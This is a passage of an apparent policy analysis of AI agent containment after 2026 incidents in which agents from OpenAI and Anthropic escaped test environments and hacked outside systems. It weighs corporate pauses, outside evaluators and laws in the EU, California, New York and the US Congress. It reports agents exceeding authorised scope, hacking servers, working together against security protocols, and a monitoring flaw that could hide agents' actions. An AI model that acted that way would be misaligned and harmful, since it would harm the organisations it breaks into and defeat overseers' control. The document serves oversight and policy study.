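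For released products, customers handle part of the response. If the monitor pauses Astra in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If it pauses Astra in the API, which software developers use, the task stops.

### Safety cases before training

In September OpenAI set out how a developer could make a safety case before training a new frontier model. The Preparedness Framework applies stricter rules once there is evidence that a model has reached a threshold. A safety case instead requires someone to argue that the work is safe before it starts. The blogger thezvi was unsure that this would be enough, but thought that fully implementing it would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice.

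By November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job that runs agents, according to Raj. The rule's value depends on who approves the case and what happens when one of its assumptions fails. In early July, for example, the break-in on the package server would have undermined any claim that agents could not reach the internet through it. Under a strict rule, the safety case would then have lost its approval until OpenAI had new evidence.

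### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research piloted a closer form of outside review at OpenAI, separate from their investigation of the breach. Each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code and documents and could talk to some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

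OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. The company received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose anything it removed. Companies have a real interest in some secrecy because they fear that evaluators could take their methods to rivals, but these terms limit what outsiders can learn about unresolved faults.

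In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Altman offered the evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments:

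- Controls during training and deployment, which include ensuring that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal and external teams.

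The clause on hacking specifies an outcome, and the rest of the Accord describes a process for achieving it. The Accord sets no standard for a sandbox or an emergency stop. It also doesn't create a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so two companies could pass very different audits. The signatories agreed to meet to develop standards.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. An alliance of more than 100 organisations that Nvidia initiated plans to develop defensive standards for agents, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. Nvidia sells the hardware on which many agents run, so it has a commercial interest in its proposals.

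In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The reports were still to come. Anthropic said in August that it planned an independent review with METR.

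The table lists the specific promises made by OpenAI and Anthropic alongside the commitments that all signatories, including those two companies, accepted under the Accord.

| Part | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI under the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised scope | Trains models to stay within permitted scope | Prompts for cyber tests state targets, actions and network limits | No access to systems "in unintended ways" |
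| Isolation | No live internet in frontier training | No internet by default in cyber tests | No method specified |
| Monitoring | Frontier training, evaluations and internal tool use | Real-time blocking in cyber tests and higher-risk training; later review of most other internal use | Monitoring in training and deployment |
| Stopping | Pause if doubt lasts 30 minutes; output ends within 35 seconds of an order | Automatic block, then end of task | No specific commitment |
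| Response with governance | Safety review between stages; board committee | Alert to a person; regular risk reports | Internal team to ensure repairs; board committee |
| Internal use | Covered, but the internet ban applies only to research | Covered, most strictly in cyber tests and higher-risk training | Training covered; testing not named |
| Outside check | Four evaluators under agreement | METR review planned | Independent auditor or evaluator |

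### The pauses and the pledge to pause

Both companies stopped work in 2026 at some cost to themselves.

| Work stopped | Duration | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: employees' use of a long-running model | Ended some weeks before 20 July | Limited access with new monitoring |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
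| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Restart under new security requirements |
| Anthropic: outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August | New practices for testers |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, some longer | Most training resumed with a new classifier |
| OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Restart without internet access |
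| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | More training planned on the same base model |

Singh says the escape that led to the 11-day halt happened on 2 September. OpenAI gives a later date, 20 September, which fits an 11-day halt ending on 1 October.

The pauses show that a developer can interrupt training when it thinks the risk is high enough. They are weaker evidence that a written promise will make it do so. The Astra slowdown followed from a rule in the Preparedness Framework, but companies chose most of the other pauses after something had gone wrong, and decided for themselves when to resume. Altman described shelving GPT-6.1 Astra as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

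Anthropic had already weakened its written commitment in February, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic's August post makes a related argument that a company can put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, but slowing the whole field requires verifiable coordination between government and industry. A company that pauses alone may fall behind. But the exception applies when competition is close, which is also when a company is under the most pressure to compromise on safety.

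Anthropic's record on its existing safeguards is mixed too. For eleven months, to April 2026, it failed to run its bioweapon filters on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It disclosed the gap itself in the August risk report. In the same report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

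The earliest of the escapes Anthropic disclosed in July went undetected for about three months. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, points out in a letter that Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts only two days after OpenAI disclosed its own breach. Anthropic concedes that its earlier security work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testers. It has since added a pre-release test in which the task is misconfigured and cannot be solved within the permitted scope, but it warns that finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult.

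## Laws already made: the European Union, California, New York and Illinois

OpenAI and Anthropic can rewrite or drop most of their containment promises whenever they choose. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois limit that freedom. All four impose mainly process duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026. It found that all nine call for a framework, its publication (often with redactions), a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risk. Lawmakers finalized the EU and state laws before the July breach and had catastrophes in mind, so the laws apply awkwardly to an escape that does limited damage.

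### The European Union: Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that could spread widely across the EU because of a model's capabilities or reach. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. CSIS notes that the EU can also designate models below its threshold.

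Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks from developing the model. They must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The duty to mitigate matters most for containment, because a company can breach it even if it has described its methods honestly and followed them.

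The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists possible causes such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. An agent could escape without meeting that definition, for example by breaking into another firm's server while its developer can still shut it down, although the cyber offence category might then apply.

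#### The framework and the model report

A signatory's *framework* describes the process it uses for all its models. It sets out the levels of risk the company will accept and why, the safeguards it will add when a model reaches a higher level, who is responsible, and when it will run lighter tests between full evaluations. The *model report* covers a single model, and the company normally sends it to the AI Office by the time that model reaches the market. It explains how the company assessed the risks, why it found them acceptable, and under what conditions that conclusion would no longer hold. For example, a conclusion that relied on a closed network would no longer hold if someone discovered a route from that network to the internet.

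CSIS points out that the Act does not require outside evaluation. The Code requires it with some exceptions, such as when a model is at least as safe as one already assessed.

One containment-like technical measure in the chapter is meant to protect the developer's own model. Signatories are to put sandboxes, such as virtual machines, around the model so that it cannot copy out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are very large files, so a sandbox that stops them from leaving may still let through the short commands an agent needs to attack someone else.

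The Code also sets deadlines for a first report of a serious incident. A company has two days after learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

#### Internal use under EU law

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A prototype that the developer never plans to release therefore seems to fall outside Article 55. OpenAI described the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack as this kind of prototype.

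The rules apply differently to a model on its way to release, because Article 55 covers risks from development and the Code applies throughout a model's life. The company must state in its model report how it has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The AI Office would then learn about internal use, but perhaps only after it had gone on for months.

#### What signing changes, and what the Commission can do

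Signing the Code is voluntary. A signatory may rely on it to show that it complies with Article 55 until an official European standard exists. A company that has not signed must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Only a standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, but the Commission must take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

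The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI told the public about the breach. The Commission can now demand documents and information, and evaluate a model itself through an interface or the source code. It can also require a company to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for supplying misleading information or refusing access for an evaluation.

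The power to restrict or recall a model concerns its availability on the market, so it could take a dangerous product away from customers but would do little about a research model that only the developer runs.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies from an earlier stage, covering anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a research variant of a very large model will usually exceed the threshold too. Most of the duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

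A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. Those closest to containment are:

- assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight;
- reviewing safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
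- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- internal governance to ensure that the company carries out its own processes.

These items deal mostly with response and governance. The statute does not mention an agent's permissions, the isolation of test networks or the ability to stop an agent, and its cybersecurity item concerns the theft or alteration of unreleased weights. SB 1047, a stronger California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models. CSIS calls this one of the bill's most controversial provisions and reports that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes it.

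The developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it removes, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

#### Catastrophic risk from internal use

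SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

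The July agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision, though nothing in the published accounts suggests damage near $1 billion. The law could still apply, because its definition depends on what might happen. A developer whose agents have broken into one company may well face a material risk that they will do far more damage next time.

The word "foreseeable" could give a developer a defence. Reed and colleagues observe that regulation relies on companies being able to predict the risks they create, which is harder with autonomous AI. They cite an argument that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. But each escape weakens that defence. After an agent reached Hugging Face's systems in May 2026, OpenAI would have found it hard to argue that a second intrusion was unforeseeable.

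Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records law. They give the state some information about models that nobody outside the company can use, which a law that applied only from release would not provide. But the office receives only the developer's summary of its own assessment, and the law gives the office no power to demand the underlying tests.

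The public learns less, because a developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a new model. Giving a model to an outsider mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. A company could therefore test a prototype on another firm's machines, as in the tests with outside hosts that went wrong in 2026, and never have to publish a report on that model.

#### Incident reports

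A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The law does not require the developer to tell any organisation whose systems its agent entered.

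Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

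None of the 2026 escapes is known to have injured anyone, so most would be reportable only as deception, if at all. But an agent can leave its authorised scope without deceiving anyone. Newsom seems to have noticed this gap, since his September executive order asked experts to consider extending the definition to loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack", as Random Lengths News put it in *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

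#### Penalties and whistleblowers

Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Violations include making a prohibited false statement and failing to publish a required document, report an incident or comply with their own framework. Penalizing the last of these failures closes the gap that the Massachusetts toxic chemicals law left open.

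For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's percentage would allow a fine fifteen times as large, and the difference grows with revenue. SB 53 also doesn't define "per violation". If an agent test violates the framework in thousands of separate runs over five days, a court would have to decide whether that is one violation or many. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

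California depends on what companies tell it, so employees may be its best source. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern. An engineer who maintains a package server might not be covered by these provisions, although California's general whistleblower law would still apply.

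### Outside verification in California

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 creates a status for expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 regulates everyone who sells a certain kind of AI audit. The text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the law does not require any developer to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. A California State Senate press release from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also calls the framework voluntary. Some coverage suggested that audits were now compulsory, including the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

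SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for verifiers, including technical expertise, management of conflicts of interest and independence from the company they assess. The company may pay the verifier at market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. This rules out the most direct financial conflict, but a verifier that wants repeat business still has a reason to favor the company. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending verifiers or ending their status that consider failures such as misleading audit reports and cybersecurity lapses.

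A developer's main incentive to hire an auditor is legal. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Another California law, AB 316, bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously. The first version of the audit law would have given developers civil immunity for harm from models that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). An undemanding certifier could then have left victims without a remedy. The final law avoids that danger by leaving out the immunity, but this also removes much of the incentive to seek an audit.

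From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered people from offering or conducting "covered" audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). These audits assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, which seems to include checking whether it follows its SB 53 framework. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, registered auditors may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must give the results, the audit's limitations, the fixes needed and whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

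Newsom's order of 18 September, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), brought several deadlines forward. Its stated reasons include AI agents that at times worked together to defeat companies' security protocols. The order imposes no new duty on developers (The Korea Times, *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). The revised dates for the verifier criteria and the registry, taken from Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, are listed below with the other deadlines.

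| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | Recommendations due on verifiers inside laboratories, outside checks of frameworks, a kill switch and wider incident reporting |
| 1 January 2027 | SB 813 takes effect; first yearly state report on critical safety incidents due |
| 1 May 2027 | Criteria for independent verification organisations due |
| 1 December 2027 | Auditor registry due |
| 1 January 2029 | Ban on covered audits by unregistered auditors |

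Even on the faster timetable, California would not have a state-recognised verifier until almost a year after the July breach. Until then, a developer that wants an outside check has to arrange its own, as OpenAI did with METR and three other evaluators.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. CSIS adds that it lacks the whistleblower protections in most of the other frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it did not apply to the summer's escapes.

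The shorter deadline would help in a case such as the Medicare portal, where OpenAI wrote to the Australian government weeks after logging its agent's access, but only if the event counts as an incident under the law. The Medicare case might not, because the harm appears to have been small.

Illinois's SB 315, approved by June 2026, requires an independent audit every year. California and New York both considered a similar rule and dropped it. New York's was part of the original RAISE bill and met fierce opposition, CSIS reports. In California, a July 2025 amendment to SB 53 would have required developers to hire a third-party evaluator, but the final text left this out. Both states instead ask developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

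The pilot review at OpenAI found gaps in the company's monitoring that nobody could have learned of from a published framework, and a compulsory audit might find similar ones. A yearly audit may still come too late, because a company can train and replace a model between audits. The audit's value will also depend on how much the auditor can see.

### Whether a weak framework is enough

A developer might comply with SB 53 by writing a vague framework and then following it. The statute requires the developer to describe its approach to each subject, but it sets no level of safety that the approach must reach. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and said that it relied on transparency to ensure safety.

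Penalizing developers for breaking their own frameworks could discourage them from making precise promises. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing had been in its SB 53 framework, the slow shutdown in September could have been a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million. A company lawyer would have a reason to replace the number with a promise that staff will respond "promptly".

There is some sign of this difference in practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for legal compliance, covers less internal use than the monitoring it later promised voluntarily. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the framework predates the breach and the promise followed it. OpenAI has also rewritten its safety framework since then and asked California to toughen a safety law, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. These steps suggest that OpenAI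 doesn't want only the weakest possible duty.

Defenders of these laws can reply that publication, audits and the rule against false statements discourage weak frameworks. Publication lets customers, journalists and legislators compare companies' promises. A company that weakens its framework must also publish the new version and its reasons, but it may still make the change. Anthropic drew press attention when it dropped its pledge to pause, and it did not reverse the decision. Readers also can't see whether a company does what it has published. The public learned of the lapse in Anthropic's bioweapon filters because Anthropic disclosed it.

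SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about compliance with their frameworks. A developer therefore takes a risk if it publishes a modest framework but claims better safeguards elsewhere. The rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. For example, a developer might repair a server and say that its agents can no longer reach the internet. If it honestly and reasonably believed this, it has not broken the rule, even if the agents do so the next day.

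Audits are the most promising part of the reply, but their value depends largely on what the auditor measures. A company with low standards will easily pass an audit that checks only whether it followed them, while an auditor who also judges whether the standards are good enough can fail a weak framework. SB 813's verifiers should have the expertise to do that, but no developer has to hire one. Newsom's order raised the possibility of requiring developers to have their frameworks checked against standards that a verifier considers adequate, which would directly answer the objection.

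The objection is therefore largely right about what California requires a framework to contain. The law penalizes companies for breaking or misrepresenting their frameworks, but does much less to ensure that the frameworks are good. The objection is weaker in the EU, where Article 55 requires companies to mitigate systemic risk and the Commission can order further safeguards if a framework is inadequate. But the EU allows less public scrutiny, because the Code asks signatories to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where necessary.

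### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models. By then OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had also interacted unexpectedly with the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* quotes a spokesperson saying the company looked forward to providing the information.

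A subpoena compels a company to hand over information. It does not mean investigators have found a violation, as Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* points out. Bonta's announcement does not name SB 53 as the subpoena's legal basis, although it says his office is monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws. He did address internal use, saying that developers have a legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks by their models "during model testing and development" as well as after release.

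To bring a case under SB 53, Bonta would have to show that OpenAI broke a commitment in its framework, failed to report a qualifying incident, made a misleading statement, or failed to publish or send a required document. Proof that the agents escaped would not be enough. The subpoena could help because the evidence for most of these violations is inside the company. If the framework contained no relevant commitment about research tests, the breach might not violate it, and Bonta would have to rely on other laws.

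Officials elsewhere have acted without a frontier AI law of this kind. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird wrote to Sam Altman asking for information about the breach. Alabama followed with a subpoena, and the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". Alabama's demands include the names of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web. Those people could tell investigators what managers knew before the breach, but employees may be less willing to raise concerns in writing if a state could obtain their names.

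Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless it accepts third-party oversight, Tom's Hardware reports. Such an order would go well beyond SB 53, which lets California's attorney general seek only financial penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework. The Federal Trade Commission is conducting an industry-wide probe into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls it the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so whether it can be enforced in future depends partly on Congress.

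## The FRONTIER Act and the companies' rival proposals

California's law lets a developer decide how good its framework should be and doesn't require an outsider to judge it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest companies nationwide to let outsiders judge their frameworks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

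They had started work well before the breach. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, says Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, motivated her to join him. In June they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The FRONTIER Act is the part about catastrophic risk.

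### Who the bill covers

The bill applies to models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in California's SB 53. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on a company's size, measured together with its affiliates over the previous 36 months. Each tier adds to the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Size test | Main duties added |
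|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Public report on each new model at release; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published framework; yearly audit; registration; regular summaries of the risks of internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

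The bill covers models that a company makes available or uses in commerce, and its main duties extend to internal use. It would probably therefore cover a large research prototype that the developer never planned to release, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but finds two loopholes in its coverage. A company enters the top tier only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test, so a research company could spend well over $10 billion and stay out because its revenue was too low. If its revenue were below $50 million, it would not need a framework at all. King would make either test sufficient.

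King is also concerned that the government could raise the computing threshold but never lower it. Better training methods might produce an equally dangerous model with less computing power, and the bill would not cover it. He suggests letting the government lower the threshold too, or also covering any model that scores high enough on tests of dangerous abilities.

### What a framework must contain

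A large developer would have to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company:

- sets risk thresholds and checks whether each model's capabilities reach them;
- decides whether to release a model or use it internally;
- uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- secures unreleased model weights;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
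- makes sure its own staff carry out the framework.

It must also explain how the company draws on accepted standards and when it updates the document. As in SB 53, the list does not cover an agent's permissions, the isolation of test networks or the ability to stop an agent.

The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could fill that gap. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and would have to review them every year. These might require developers to write down the authorised scope of every test that uses agents. But because the bill defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, a developer could challenge any rule aimed at smaller escapes.

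The same 180-day deadline applies to the rules for licensing verifiers and to the criteria for when a change to a model or framework is large enough to trigger new duties. For each set of rules, the Under Secretary must publish a proposal and consider public comments. Developers would have a year from enactment to publish their frameworks, which leaves them about six months after the rules are due.

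### The yearly audit and the licensed verifier

Each year, every large developer would have to hire an auditor to check whether it had "substantially complied" with its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the company, and the fee could not depend on the result. Within 30 days, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

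A very large developer must also hire an independent verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough. King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the goals and licenses private regulators that compete over how to reach them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the process would work as follows:

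1. An applicant gives the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests, methods and staff. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.
2. The developer chooses a licensed verifier and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
3. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate changes before the government sees the findings.
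4. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommended corrections. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough.
5. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the verifier must report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion.

The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident. Some of these deadlines are still slow for work on agents. In early July, OpenAI resumed its tests about three days after its package server crashed, so a verifier that took the full seven days would have reported after the tests had restarted.

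#### The standard of adequacy

The verifier must judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model passes if its expected benefits are greater than the probability of a catastrophe with the current safeguards in place, multiplied by the loss it would cause.

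A model with benefits worth $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss would pass, because the expected loss is only $10 billion. A better sandbox that cost $100 million and halved the probability would prevent $5 billion in expected losses, fifty times its cost, but the definition would not require it because the model already passes. The definition also allows more risk for a model that promises larger benefits. The Under Secretary could set stricter minimum requirements for frameworks, but the verifier's own test would still weigh expected losses against benefits.

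#### What happens if the developer refuses

The bill penalises a very large developer for failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or ignoring its report. It doesn't expressly require the developer to make the verifier's corrections, although the Under Secretary's rules might. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a company that expects a correction to cost more than it saves won't make it unless the law enforces it. The government would still have a record of any refusal.

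Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Their main risk would be losing their licence if a model they had assessed turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. They could keep it by showing that they had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make, which gives them a strong reason to report problems in writing.

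### Incident reports

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's. It covers "a foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include a model "evading control" of its developer or user, and the bill adds help with cyber weapons to SB 53's list. It excludes publicly available information, lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

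A critical safety incident is any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- "loss of control" of a model;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The bill doesn't define loss of control. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the federal version could be much wider. A developer could argue that it has control of any model it can shut down, a reading close to the EU Code's definition. The government could answer that agents are already out of control if they attack a company without being told to. The bill gives the Under Secretary no express power to settle the question.

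Deception doesn't count if it happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". Loss of control has no such exception, so a developer couldn't avoid reporting it merely because it happened during a test. The exception also wouldn't cover deception during a test such as ExploitGym, which is designed to measure hacking skill, not to make a model deceive its developer.

A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovery.

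When the sponsors announced the bill, Representative Erin Houchin called that week's breach "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). But her bill would keep the reports confidential. State attorneys general could ask to receive them, and Congress would get a yearly report with anonymised totals from January 2028. The bill would not require the developer to notify the public or the organisation its agents had entered.

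The bill is also weaker than California's law, SB 53, in two ways that affect how officials learn of problems. It omits the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft. Its general ban on false statements applies only to the report a developer publishes when it releases a model, while SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk more widely.

### Emergency orders and penalties

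The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that finds such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, but would first have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem if there was time.

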